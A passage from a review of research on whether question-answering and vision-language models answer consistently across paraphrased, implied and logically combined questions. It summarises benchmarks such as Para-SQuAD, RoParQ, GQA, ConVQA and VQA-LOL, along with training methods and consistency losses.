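| BERT (Gan and Ng) | 90.8 → 87.6 | 89.3 → 63.2 |
| BERT-large (Xu and colleagues) | 93.3 → 91.0 | 92.5 → 79.6 |

On the hostile set, Xu and colleagues' BERT-base lost 32.3 points, while their BERT-large lost 12.9. Even without training on any generated questions, BERT-large scored higher on this set than Gan and Ng's BERT did after retraining (73.9). The larger model evidently depends much less on word matching, although it still lost 7 of its 49 right answers.

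On the mild set, model size made little difference. BERT-base dropped 2.7 points and BERT-large dropped 2.3. This fits the idea that the two sets test different weaknesses, and that a model can largely stop relying on word matching and still score slightly lower after small edits to the question.

The two BERT-base models differ by 6.4 points on the hostile set, though neither had any protection against rephrasing. Some of this gap may be because Shinoda and colleagues trained their model on fewer questions. But since two ordinary models can differ this much, the gains of 4 to 9 points from the two later methods are weak evidence that the methods work.

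### Para-SQuAD

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Question-Answering Models to Paraphrased Questions*, Alting von Geusau and Bloem (2021) tested whether models recognise that two questions have the same meaning. They first ran question-answering models on Dev-Para, an existing set of rephrased questions, and performance fell. They then built Para-SQuAD from the SQuAD development set. They say its question pairs are similar in meaning but differ in sentence structure, the kind of change that Gan and Ng's strict similarity filter tends to exclude.

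Alting von Geusau and Bloem used three pretrained models, BERT, GPT-2, and XLNet, to turn each question into a sentence embedding, a single vector for the whole question. If a model treats two questions as equivalent, their vectors should lie close together. When the researchers plotted the vectors, only BERT seemed to place the paired questions near each other reliably.

A plot of question vectors can suggest why a model fails on rephrasings, but it doesn't measure accuracy, and two questions with nearly identical vectors can still get different answers. BERT did best in this comparison but was among the models that lost accuracy in Gan and Ng's tests.

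### Language models and questions without a passage

Recent research has mostly moved from SQuAD to questions that a language model must answer from memory. Two papers from 2025 and 2026 cite Gan and Ng but tested their models on other questions, and none of the studies above used a model that recent. It is therefore still unclear how current language models would do on the 1,062 mild questions or the 56 hostile ones.

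*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) used multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and mathematics. Two language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, each wrote one rephrasing of every question. Choi then asked a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, each of the three wordings with the answer options in eight different orders. Choi kept a question only if the model answered one or two of its three wordings correctly in all eight orders.

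That selection left 10,274 of 31,610 questions, or 33%. The share roughly measures how inconsistent Llama-3.1-8B was, but it overstates the effect of wording. If the model answered one wording correctly in all eight option orders and another in only seven, the question could enter the dataset because of a single error caused by the order of the options.

To compare models, Choi computes each model's accuracy on the three wordings of a question, takes the standard deviation and averages it over all questions. The final score is

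XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation)

A higher score means steadier answers, and each extra point halves the average spread. On general knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.19, which is an average spread of 0.22. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored best, at 3.43, which is an average spread of 0.09. If a model gets two wordings of a question entirely right and the third entirely wrong, the spread (standard deviation) for that question is about 0.47. Claude's average would result if this happened on about a fifth of the questions and the rest were perfectly steady.

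Neither figure measures performance on ordinary questions, because Choi selected questions on which Llama-3.1-8B was inconsistent. This makes that model's score look worse than it would on a random sample. Claude may also have had an advantage on the wordings it wrote. The ranking suggests that larger models are usually more consistent. Within the Llama family, the score rose from 2.19 with 8 billion parameters to 3.22 with 70 billion, but only to 3.27 with 405 billion.

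Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report results for a stronger model, GPT-5, in *Hallucination-R1*. They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write rephrasings that cause errors. The rephrasing model earned a reward if another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged that a rephrasing kept the meaning, and a larger one if the rephrasing also made a small question-answering model answer wrongly. They then tested the rephrasings on other models, counting only questions that a model had answered correctly in their original wording.

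The table gives the share of those questions that each model got wrong after they were reworded. The three datasets consist of short factual questions, and TruthfulQA's questions tend to prompt answers based on common misconceptions.

| Model | Dataset | Wrong after one rephrasing | Wrong after at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | SimpleQuestions | 9.9% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5 | PopQA | 8.3% | 17.6% |
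| GPT-5 | TruthfulQA | 6.2% | 14.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SimpleQuestions | 38.1% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | PopQA | 49.8% | 65.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | TruthfulQA | 41.9% | 55.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SimpleQuestions | 34.8% | 71.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PopQA | 36.5% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 55.1% | 87.0% |

GPT-5 was far steadier than the other two models, but a single rewording still made 6% to 10% of its right answers wrong. If each rephrasing of a TruthfulQA question had an independent 6.2% chance of causing an error, GPT-5 would have failed about 27% of the questions at least once in five attempts. The actual figure was 14.6% because the failures were concentrated in certain questions. Its answers to the rest seem to have been quite stable.

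These rates are probably higher than an ordinary user would see, because the rephrasings came from a model trained to cause errors. On TruthfulQA, rephrasings from the same small model made Llama-3.1-8B fail on 34% of questions before that training and 55% after it. Yu and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether each rephrasing kept the meaning and whether each answer was correct, and they acknowledge that its errors could affect the results. If the judge missed a change in meaning, GPT-5's correct answer to the new question would count as a failure.

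## Do models contradict themselves on questions whose answers follow from one another?

Researchers can also test consistency by asking a second question whose answer is different but follows from the first answer. If the answer to "What color is the rose?" is "red", the answer to "Is the rose red?" must be "yes". Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh (2019), in *Are Red Roses Red?*, wrote a program to generate these implied questions for VQA and SQuAD, then tested seven models on them. When a model answered the original question correctly, it also answered the implied question correctly 71% to 75% of the time.

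In one example, an image model correctly answered "1" when asked how many birds were in a picture. It then answered no to "Is there 1 bird?", yes to "Are there 2 birds?" and no to "Are there any birds?".

### How does implication differ from rephrasing?

Two rephrasings of a question have the same answer, so each answer can be inferred from the other. An implied question usually has a different expected answer from the original, and the inference often works in only one direction.

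Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman (2023), in *Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency*, treat a question and its answer together as a statement that is either true or false. "What is the color of the horse?" with the answer "white" becomes the statement that the horse is white, and "Is the horse brown?" with the answer "no" becomes the statement that it isn't brown. The first statement implies the second, but not the reverse, because a horse that isn't brown could be black. The first is therefore a sufficient condition for the second, and the second is a necessary condition for the first.

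A model contradicts itself if it accepts one statement but rejects another that follows from it, for example by saying that a horse is white and then that it is brown. These answers contradict each other whatever colour the horse actually is. A model that calls a white horse black and then says it isn't brown has made a mistake, but it hasn't contradicted itself.

Some question-answer pairs imply each other. Tascon-Morales and colleagues give the example of answering "yes" to "Is this a vegetarian pizza?" and "no" to "Does the pizza have meat on it?" Even these questions aren't rephrasings, since their correct answers are opposites. A flip rate isn't useful for implied questions because a changed answer is often correct. But implied questions can expose a model that answers "yes" to everything, because the correct answer to some of them is "no".

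Models that give consistent answers when a question is reworded can still contradict themselves when it is reversed. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), three vision-language models kept their answer about an object's colour 93.9% of the time when the wording changed. When the researchers reversed a question about size to "Which is smaller?", agreement was 48% to 54%, close to chance. The paper attributes this to models matching keywords instead of making a comparison.

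Jing, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints*, present pairs of questions that they describe as logically equivalent, but in one pair the implication runs only one way. A model answered yes to "Has the batter hit the ball?" but said that the ball was flying towards the batter. Those answers conflict because a hit ball should be flying away. However, "away" doesn't imply a hit, because a ball that the batter missed also flies away from him once it has passed.

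### How the program writes an implied question

The program uses only the original question q and its correct answer a, not the image or passage, to produce a new question q′ and answer a′. For any image or passage, if a is the correct answer to q, then a′ is the correct answer to q′.

For VQA, every implied question is a yes/no question. The table shows the three types, generated from the question "What room is this?" and its answer, "bathroom". Coverage is the share of VQA questions from which the program can generate an implied question of that type.

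| Type | Coverage | Implied question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical equivalence | 56.8% | Is this a bathroom? | Yes |
| Necessary condition | 50.2% | Is there a bathroom in the picture? | Yes |
| Mutual exclusion | 34.6% | Is this a kitchen? | No |

To create a logical equivalence, the program parses the question, combines it with the answer into a statement, and turns the statement into a yes/no question. For example, "Who painted the wall?" with the answer "man" becomes "Did the man paint the wall?"

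Simple rules generate the questions that test a necessary condition. They turn "How many birds?" into "Are there any birds?", and they turn a noun answer into a question about whether that thing is in the picture.

For mutual exclusion, it replaces the answer with an incompatible one. It replaces a word with its opposite or another member of the same category from WordNet, so "bathroom" becomes "kitchen", and it replaces a number n with n + 1. A language model then adds small words such as "the" where needed.

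The program can write at least one implied question for 67.3% of VQA questions.

SQuAD needs a different approach because its answers have to be words from the passage, which rules out yes and no. The program merges the question and answer into a statement, such as "Zhenjin died in 1285", and then generates a question about another part of the statement. The table gives one example of each type, with the original answer in bold.

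| Part asked about | Coverage | Statement | Implied question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 29.3% | Zhenjin died in **1285** | Who died in 1285? Zhenjin |
| Direct object | 10.0% | Denmark joined the EU in **1972** | What did Denmark join in 1972? the EU |
| Modifier | 29.7% | The Chinese famine began in **1331** | Which famine began in 1331? Chinese |
| Prepositional phrase | 46.1% | **Edison** received a bid in 1915 | When did Edison receive a bid? 1915 |

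At least one of these works for 73.2% of SQuAD questions.

### Does the second answer really follow?

Ribeiro and colleagues checked 100 implied questions from each dataset. Five crowdworkers rated each question's grammar and naturalness and judged whether its answer was correct, with the image or passage in front of them. The average scores were almost the same as for 100 original questions.

In the second check, workers saw only the original question and its answer. They used these to answer the implied question, or abstained if they didn't have enough information. For comparison, they also saw control questions, taken from the dataset's other questions about the same image or passage. For example, a worker told that a picture contained four zebras might be asked "Are there any zebras?" (implied) or "Is this scene taken in the wild?" (control). The table uses the majority answer for each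 question.

| | VQA, implied | VQA, control | SQuAD, implied | SQuAD, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 99% | 13% | 95% | 4% |
| Correct, of those answered | 97% | 77% | 97% | 50% |

This is good evidence that the implied answers usually follow. The controls show that workers were willing to abstain and weren't just guessing well.

However, this check can't detect a second correct answer that appears only in the passage. In one SQuAD passage, Tesla moves to Budapest in 1881 "to work under" Ferenc Puskás at the Budapest Telephone Exchange. The program used a question about which company Tesla worked for to generate "Who worked for the Budapest Telephone Exchange in 1881?", with the answer "Tesla". A model that answers "Ferenc Puskás" isn't contradicting itself, since the passage suggests that he worked there too. A worker who sees only the original question and answer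 can't know this.

Ribeiro and colleagues also print a random sample of implied questions, and some are very awkward. One is "The Mongol garrison families were earning money by the harvests of their which tenants?" Another, made from a question about what was on top of a clock tower, is "Is the area on the top of the clock tower?" A model might fail on these because the English is bad. Most of the VQA questions in the sample are clear, though.

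### Results for the image models

For each model, consistency is

implied questions answered correctly / all implied questions made from original questions that the model answered correctly

The model in the bird example scores 0 out of 3. If it had wrongly counted three birds and then denied that there were three, it would also have contradicted itself, but this wouldn't affect the score because its original answer was wrong. The score therefore measures only how reliable a model's correct answers are.

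The three image models were SAAA, a baseline with attention; Count, which has a module for counting objects; and BAN. The last row of the table shows roughly what a program that always answered "yes" would score, with the average estimated from the coverage of each type.

| Model | VQA accuracy | Logical equivalence | Necessary condition | Mutual exclusion | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
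| SAAA | 61.5% | 76.6% | 90.2% | 42.3% | 72.7% |
| Count | 65.2% | 81.2% | 92.0% | 42.8% | 75.0% |
| BAN | 64.5% | 73.1% | 87.3% | 50.4% | 72.5% |
| Always "yes" | | 100% | 100% | 0% | about 76% |

More accurate models weren't reliably more consistent. BAN was 3 points more accurate than SAAA but had almost the same average consistency.

The averages are hard to interpret because the answer to about three quarters of the implied questions is "yes". A model that always answered "yes" would score at least as well as any of the three models without understanding the image at all. None of the three always answered "yes", since each got some of the mutual exclusion questions right and some of the others wrong. But a model that is simply more inclined to answer "yes" will get a higher average.

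Giving equal weight to questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no" removes this advantage. Guessing and always answering "yes" then both score 50%, while SAAA scores about 63% and the other two models about 65%. By this measure, the models were only modestly better than chance at questions whose answers followed from their own correct answers.

Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *IQ-VQA*, applied the same rules to BUTD, BAN and Pythia. Every model was again weakest on mutual exclusion, but the scores of 60% to 68% were clearly above chance. Their version of BAN scored 61.1% on mutual exclusion, compared with 50.4% for Ribeiro and colleagues' version, but only 77.6% on necessary conditions, compared with 87.3%. It evidently said yes less often, and its average was lower (69.0% compared with 72.5%). With equal weight for yes and no, however, it scores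 about 67%, slightly higher than the other version, which is another reason not to rely on the plain average.

Some later models agree even more often. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-chat, two older open models, agreed with absurd spatial statements 78% and 75% of the time. CLIP and SigLIP, which match images with text instead of writing answers, did so only 12% and 8% of the time.

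### "Are there 2 birds?"

The models did worst on mutual exclusion questions about numbers. If the correct answer to a "how many" question is n, the program generates a question about whether there are n + 1. Guessing would get 50% of these right, but SAAA got 35.3%, BAN 32.2% and Count only 22.4%, even though Count has a module built for counting.

Adding one to the count is a sensible choice because, if a picture contains exactly two birds, the answer to "Are there 3 birds?" is no on any reading. Someone could reasonably answer yes to "Is there 1 bird?", since a picture of two birds also contains one.

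Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the failure to the training data, where numbers appear in 12.3% of the answers but only 0.3% of the questions. The models were often trained to produce a number but almost never to check one. This explains why they might be unable to interpret the "2" in "Are there 2 birds?", but a model that was only guessing should score about 50%. The lower scores make sense if the models largely ignored the number and treated the question as "Are there birds?", to which the answer is yes. That would be a form of overstability.

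### Results for the text models

The four SQuAD models were BiDAF, BiDAF with ELMo (pretrained word vectors that depend on context), R-Net and Mnemonic Reader. Their answer to an implied question counts as correct if it shares any words with the expected answer.

| Model | F1 on SQuAD | Subject | Direct object | Modifier | Prepositional phrase | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
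| BiDAF | 77.9 | 70.6% | 65.9% | 75.1% | 72.4% | 72.1% |
| BiDAF + ELMo | 81.3 | 71.2% | 69.3% | 75.8% | 72.8% | 72.9% |
| R-Net | 79.5 | 68.5% | 67.0% | 74.7% | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| Mnemonic Reader | 81.5 | 70.3% | 68.0% | 75.8% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

A model can't inflate these averages with a strategy like always answering "yes", so they are easier to trust. In one failure, BiDAF with ELMo correctly answered "1285" to "When did Zhenjin die?" but answered "Kublai" to "Who died in 1285?". The passage reads "he died before Kublai in 1285", so the model chose the name closest to the date. This resembles the word matching that Gan and Ng exploited in their adversarial questions.

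The scoring is lenient. The program generated the question "Compounds of what can add to a fire?", with the answer "oxygen", from an original question whose answer was "compounds of oxygen". A model that repeats "compounds of oxygen" gets full credit. But some answers counted as failures may be valid second answers, like Puskás. Nobody has measured how far these two errors cancel out.

All four models did worst on questions about the direct object, such as "Who did Hayk defeat?" Ribeiro and colleagues note that only about 12% of SQuAD's training questions ask about the direct object, while 53% ask about the subject, and they suggest looking into this further. The number of training questions can't explain much of the difference, though, since the models did only 1.5 to 4.7 points better on subjects than on direct objects.

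Bad English doesn't seem to be the main problem either. Some of the most awkward questions in the printed sample ask about modifiers, yet the models did best on questions of that type. A modifier is usually right next to the noun in the question, so a model that matches words can find it easily.

### What did the models learn from extra training?

Ribeiro and colleagues then retrained all seven models with implied questions added to the training data, one for each original question where the program could generate one. They tested the retrained models on new implied questions from the same program.

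They also had crowdworkers write implied questions, to see whether any improvement would carry over. The workers saw a question and its answer, without the image or passage, and wrote new questions whose answers followed from that pair. This produced 3,277 questions for VQA and 1,027 for SQuAD. Some resemble the program's questions, but others use negation, comparisons such as "more" and "less", or numbers written as words. A few need common sense, such as "Do the buses have 2 levels?", which a worker wrote from the fact that some buses are double-deckers.

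The table gives scores before and after retraining. The last column is accuracy for the image models and F1 for the text models.

| Model | Consistency, program's questions | Consistency, workers' questions | Original questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAAA | 72.7% → 94.4% | 73.0% → 75.6% | 61.5 → 60.8 |
| Count | 75.0% → 94.1% | 73.8% → 77.3% | 65.2 → 64.8 |
| BAN | 72.4% → 95.0% | 72.3% → 77.9% | 64.5 → 64.6 |
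| BiDAF | 72.1% → 79.1% | 68.2% → 70.9% | 77.9 → 76.4 |
| BiDAF + ELMo | 72.9% → 81.2% | 70.7% → 70.6% | 81.3 → 80.7 |
| R-Net | 70.9% → 79.8% | 66.5% → 68.1% | 79.5 → 79.5 |
| Mnemonic Reader | 72.2% → 81.5% | 68.7% → 73.9% | 81.5 → 81.3 |

The image models improved by 19 to 23 points on the program's questions but only 3 to 6 points on the workers' questions. If they had learned that a red rose must be red however someone asks about it, the two gains should have been much closer. Most of the improvement on the program's questions therefore seems to come from learning its templates.

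A retrained model can easily exploit these templates. In the printed examples, every question of the form "Is there a bathroom in the picture?" has the answer yes, so the model can answer correctly by recognising the phrase "in the picture", without checking the image for a bathroom.

Goel and colleagues' results fit this explanation. After they trained their models on the same kind of questions, using their own method, the models scored 97% to 98% on necessary conditions but only 77% to 80% on mutual exclusion. The retrained models' accuracy on ordinary VQA questions hardly changed, so they were not simply answering "yes" to everything. Neither study reports asking the models the same template questions about objects that weren't in the picture, which would show how much they relied on the wording.

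The text models gained less on the program's questions, only 7 to 9 points. We would expect this if templates caused much of the image models' gain, because a SQuAD template doesn't reveal the answer, and the model still has to find the right words in the passage.

The gains on the workers' questions are also uncertain. A question counts only if the model answered the original correctly, which leaves roughly 2,000 questions for each image model. With a sample that size, chance could produce a difference of up to about 3 points between two versions of a model. BAN's gain of 5.6 points is clearly larger than that, but SAAA's gain of 2.6 points is not. For the text models, which have at most 1,027 questions, chance could produce a difference of up to 4 to 5 points, and only Mnemonic Reader gained more. Retraining probably helped a little on questions written by people, and helped some models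 more than others.

Goel and colleagues collected 30,963 implied questions written by people, but asked the writers for the program's three types instead of letting them choose. Adding the program's questions to the training data raised scores on these human-written questions by 5 to 8 points, compared with 19 to 28 on the program's own. The models and the exact training differed between the two studies, but it is plausible that the gain is largest on the program's exact wording, much smaller when people write the same types of question, and perhaps smaller still when they write whatever they like.

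Ribeiro and colleagues also tested SAAA on GQA, a dataset of computer-generated questions about photographs that records which answers follow from which. Retraining raised its consistency on GQA from 59.3% to 64.7%, while its accuracy fell from 41.4% to 40.4%. This is better evidence of real learning than the scores on the program's own questions, because different software generated the GQA questions. *Sunny and Dark Outside?!*, by Ray, Sikka and colleagues, introduced another such dataset, ConVQA.

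Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that added questions can bring new biases and can't cover every implication or every way of asking about it. They would prefer a model that could infer from the answer "red" that the answer to "Is the rose red?" is yes, without having seen each case in training.

### Can a model draw the inference if it has the first answer?

The crowdworkers in the validity check could see the original answer, but the models answered each question separately, from the image or passage, with no record of their earlier answers. A model could therefore fail because it can't draw the inference or because it interprets the image differently the second time.

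*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) separates these possibilities for Qwen3.5-27B, a recent vision-language model. The images show objects built from 10 to 15 coloured blocks. The first question asks how many blocks there are of each colour, and correct counts determine the answer to the second, which asks which colours are most common.

At first, the model got every count right for only 3.0% of the objects. After training on 800 examples of the counting question, it did so for 68.6%. But when the researchers asked which colours were most common, it was right only 35.0% of the time. This rose to 74.2% when they gave it its own counts as text.

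The contrast is sharper for the objects the model had counted perfectly. When given its counts for these objects, it named the most common colours correctly 99.4% of the time, compared with 40.8% when given the images. So it could draw the inference almost perfectly and often produce the right counts, but it didn't combine the two when it answered from the image.

Open models without this training also contradicted themselves. Across twelve of them, the colours that a model named as most common matched its own counts for only 21.6% of the objects, compared with 2.4% expected by chance.

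The figures suggest why training a model on one question may not correct the answers that follow from it. A model that answers each question from the image alone can name a colour without first working out the counts, and training it to count doesn't change that. These images are much harder than most VQA photographs, so the figures don't show how often a current model would contradict itself about a rose or a bird.

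## How else was consistency across related questions tested and trained?

Ribeiro and colleagues' rules create an implied question from the text of a question and its answer, without using the image. Between 2019 and 2023, other researchers linked questions using detailed annotations of the image, people's common sense, and the words "not", "and" and "or". Models gave conflicting answers on all of these tests. Training on linked questions often helped with more questions of the same kind, but there is much less evidence that it helped with other kinds.

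### Questions generated from a scene graph

A scene graph lists the objects in an image, their attributes and the relations between them. In *GQA*, Hudson and Manning (2019) used the scene graphs of 113,018 photographs to generate 22.7 million questions from 524 sentence patterns. Their program stores each question with the steps needed to answer it. For "What color is the apple on the white table?", the steps are to find the white table, find the apple on it and look up the apple's colour.

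The program uses these steps to work out which other answers follow. If there is a red apple to the left of a white plate, then the plate is to the right of the apple and there is a red fruit to the left of the plate. To measure consistency, Hudson and Manning take each question that a model answered correctly, calculate the model's accuracy on the questions whose answers follow from that one, and average the results.

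| Model | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the type of question | 31.3% | 54.3% |
| Image only | 17.8% | 62.4% |
| Question only | 41.1% | 68.7% |
| BUTD | 49.7% | 78.7% |
| MAC, designed for questions with several steps | 54.1% | 81.6% |
| People | 89.3% | 98.4% |

MAC answered 81.6% of the implied questions correctly, while people got almost all of them right. MAC's score is less impressive than it looks, because a model given only the question scored 68.7% and one given only the image scored 62.4%. These scores weaken Hudson and Manning's argument that consistency is harder than accuracy to improve by guessing. A model given only the image gives the same answer to every question about it. If that answer is "yes", the model may still look consistent, because the questions that follow from a "yes" often have the answer "yes" too.

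Ray and colleagues also used scene graphs for part of their dataset, ConVQA. Each set of questions is about one fact. For example, if a cup is white, the set can include "Is the cup white?", "Is the cup black?" and "What color is the cup?" They generated 255,910 of these logical sets, and crowdworkers removed wrong or unnatural questions from a smaller test set.

### Questions that need common sense

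For the other part of ConVQA, crowdworkers took a question and answer from VQA v2.0 and wrote related questions that required common sense. If a pizza is vegetarian, for example, the answer to "Is there pepperoni on the pizza?" must be no. These sets are harder to produce by rule, because the rules would have to include facts such as that pepperoni is meat.

Ray and colleagues' main measure is perfect consistency, the share of sets in which a model answers every question correctly. BUTD achieved this on 36.3% of the logical sets and 26.1% of the common-sense sets. These figures are low partly because a set doesn't count if the model gets even one question wrong. BUTD answered 60% of the common-sense questions correctly. If its mistakes had been random, it would have got 22% of three-question sets and 13% of four-question sets entirely right. Ray and colleagues also report "average consistency",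 but this is the average accuracy within a set and is almost identical to ordinary accuracy.

In *SQuINTing at VQA Models*, Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020) gave workers questions that need reasoning, such as "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?", and had them write sub-questions about what a person would need to see to answer, such as "Are the bananas mostly green or yellow?" The workers wrote about 238,000 sub-questions. Other workers, who saw the sub-questions and their answers but not the image, answered 89.3% of the main questions correctly, compared with 52% when they had neither the image nor the sub-questions.

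Consistency here is the share of sub-questions that a model answers correctly when it has answered the main question correctly. Pythia scored 71.7%. A model can fail a sub-question without contradicting itself. For example, it might recognise a ripe banana by its black spots and still get the question about its colour wrong. Tascon-Morales and colleagues annotated 2,000 yes/no pairs from this dataset and found that one answer implied the other, but not vice versa, in 71% of them. Each answer implied the other in 17%, and neither implied the other in the remaining 12%.

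Selvaraju and colleagues then trained Pythia on the sub-questions. Their full method, SQuINT, also penalises the model for attending to different parts of the image when it answers the main question and the sub-question. When asked "Is the man airborne?", for example, the model should attend to the man's feet, as it would if asked whether they were on the ground. The last column in the table is calculated from the published results.

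| Training | Consistency | Consistency on balanced sub-questions | Sub-questions right when the main answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Pythia | 71.7% | 75.7% | 57.6% |
| With sub-questions | 76.2% | 74.6% | 64.3% |
| SQuINT | 76.8% | 75.8% | 64.8% |

SQuINT raised consistency by 5.1 points, but 4.5 of those came from training on the sub-questions alone. On a version of the sub-questions balanced to stop models from exploiting biases in the answers, the gain was only 0.1 points. Most of the printed sub-questions have the answer "yes", so the model may have learned to say "yes" more often.

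The last column also suggests that SQuINT made the model better at answering sub-questions in general, rather than making the two answers depend more on each other. Accuracy on the sub-questions rose by 7 points when the main answer was wrong, more than it did when the main answer was right.

### "Not", "and" and "or"

In *VQA-LOL*, Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues (2020) combined yes/no questions whose answers all the annotators agreed on. For one photograph, the answer to "Is there beer?" is yes and the answer to "Is the man wearing shoes?" is no, so the answer to "Is there beer and is the man not wearing shoes?" must be yes.

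VQA-Compose contains 1.25 million of these questions. A second set, VQA-Supplement, combines VQA questions with others based on image captions and lists of objects. Some of its questions are about an absent object similar to one in the image, such as a wine glass when the image shows a bottle.

LXMERT, a pretrained image-and-text model, answered 86.7% of ordinary yes/no questions correctly but only 50.8% of VQA-Compose and 50.5% of VQA-Supplement, where guessing would score 50%. It could still answer the simple questions that make up the combined ones in VQA-Compose. When Gokhale and colleagues combined those answers using the correct logic, 86.4% of the results were correct.

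Training LXMERT on VQA-Compose raised its score on that dataset to 85.0% and its score on VQA-Supplement, which it hadn't trained on, to 80.9%. Gokhale and colleagues also built LOL, a model with modules that identify the type of question and the connecting words. Its loss has an extra term based on the limits that probability theory places on combined statements. If the model gives "there is beer" a probability of 0.9 and "the man isn't wearing shoes" 0.8, the probability that both are true must be between 0.7 and 0.8. The middle of that range is above 0.5, so the extra term pushes the model towards answering yes to the combined question.

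When trained on both sets, LOL scored 82.4% on VQA-Compose and 87.8% on VQA-Supplement. The extra term accounted for only 1.3 and 0.3 points of these scores, respectively. Some VQA-Supplement questions are easier because one part can settle the answer. For example, the answer to "Is he wearing a hat and is there a bowl?" is no whenever there is no bowl, whether or not he is wearing a hat.

Asai and Hajishirzi (2020), in *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering*, applied logical rules to questions about text. One rule reverses a comparison. If the answer to "Does the sun look larger from Mercury or Earth?" is "Mercury", then the answer to the same question with "smaller" must be "Earth". Another rule links causes and effects. If a tsunami makes wood wetter, and wetter wood weathers more, then a tsunami increases weathering.

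They used these rules to add questions to the training data. They also added a penalty for giving different probabilities to the correct answers of linked questions. For a reversed pair, the penalty is

L_sym = |ln p(a | q) − ln p(a′ | q′)|

where q and q′ are the two questions and a and a′ their correct answers. The penalty is zero if the model gives both correct answers a probability of 0.1, so the model still needs the ordinary loss to learn the right answers. The table shows how often the answers of RoBERTa, a text model similar to BERT, broke the rules before and after training.

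| Dataset | Rule violations | Accuracy or F1 |
|---|---|---|
| WIQA, about causes and effects | 12.0% → 5.8% | 77.5 → 78.5 |
| QuaRel, about comparing quantities | 19.2% → 10.3% | 80.0 → 85.0 |
| HotpotQA, comparison questions only | 65.2% → 7.2% | 75.5 → 76.9 |

The improvement on HotpotQA is very large, but the original training data contained no linked pairs, so the model had never had to distinguish "which one is" from "which one is not". The added questions alone cut violations to 6.3%, slightly lower than with the penalty.

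Asai and Hajishirzi also tried adding questions reworded with synonyms instead of logical rules. This didn't help on WIQA, but on QuaRel it reduced violations from 19.2% to 14.5%, close to the 13.5% reached with the logical questions and no penalty. Ordinary rephrasings can also improve logical consistency, at least on a small dataset.

Even so, Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *BECEL*, found that text models, too, handle reworded questions far better than questions whose meaning is reversed. On yes/no questions about passages, the smaller version of ELECTRA, another pretrained text model, changed its answer on only 7.1% of rephrased questions but kept the same answer on 63.7% of reversed ones. For BERT-base, the figures were 20.5% and 87.2%.

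### A loss for implication

Tascon-Morales and colleagues wrote a loss for any pair in which one statement implies another. Let π₁ be the probability that a model gives to the statement that implies the other, and π₂ the probability of the statement that follows from it. The loss is

L_cons = −(1 − π₂) ln(1 − π₁) − π₁ ln π₂

The table applies it to the earlier example of the white horse, with three pairs of probabilities.

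| π₁, "the horse is white" | π₂, "the horse isn't brown" | L_cons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.19 |

In the top row, the loss is −0.7 × ln 0.1 − 0.9 × ln 0.3, or 1.61 + 1.08. The model can reduce this loss by answering that the horse isn't brown, as in the middle row, but can reduce it further by dropping the correct answer "white", as in the bottom row. Tascon-Morales and colleagues therefore add L_cons, multiplied by a weight λ, to the ordinary loss for wrong answers. As they increased λ, consistency kept rising, but accuracy eventually fell.

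VQA datasets don't usually record which answers imply others. For SQuINT's dataset, a version of BERT trained to predict these implications from the text of the questions and answers was right about 79% of the time.

They measured consistency as the share of implications that a model didn't violate:

consistency = 1 − violations / all implications

A violation occurs when the model gets the first answer right and the one that follows from it wrong. A model that got every question wrong would therefore score 100%, so the measure makes sense only alongside accuracy. Tascon-Morales and colleagues demonstrated the problem by reversing the second answer in each of LXMERT's contradictory pairs. Consistency rose from 76.2% to 87.6%, but accuracy fell from 75.1% to 65.8%.

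Training with their loss gave smaller gains without this drawback. LXMERT's consistency rose to 78.8% and BAN's from 69.5% to 70.4%, with almost no change in accuracy. Training BAN with SQuINT's attention penalty instead raised its consistency to 69.9%, another sign that the penalty has little effect. On a dataset of retinal images, where the implications between diagnosis and symptoms were already known, their loss raised a medical model's consistency from 90.0% to 95.8% and its accuracy from 81.2% to 83.6%.

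*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022) introduced *ConCoRD*, which corrects contradictions after a model has answered. It uses a second model to estimate which candidate answers imply or contradict each other, then re-ranks the candidates. This improved performance on ConVQA and other tasks without retraining the original model.

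### Did training help with new kinds of question?

Ray and colleagues' two kinds of question allow a fairly direct test. They trained BUTD on logical and common-sense questions, then added a "consistency teacher", which works in three steps:

1. A generator takes a question and its answer, such as "Who is on court?" and "man", and writes a related question, such as "Is the tennis court empty?"
2. The VQA model answers the new question.
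3. A checker decides whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, and the VQA model is confident, its answer becomes a new training example.

The checker was 90% accurate on logical questions but only 64% accurate when the test included common-sense questions. In one case, it accepted that a man wearing sneakers implied the answer "street" to the question "Where is this photo?" Like the filter in Shah and colleagues' cycle-consistency training, the checker tends to discard the questions the model gets wrong.

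The table shows perfect consistency after each kind of training.

| Additional training | Logical sets | Common-sense sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 26.1% |
| Common-sense questions | 34.5% | 26.4% |
| Logical and common-sense questions | 54.7% | 24.7% |
| The same, with the teacher | 54.6% | 25.9% |
| The same, with the teacher and more questions about scene-graph images | 51.4% | 27.5% |

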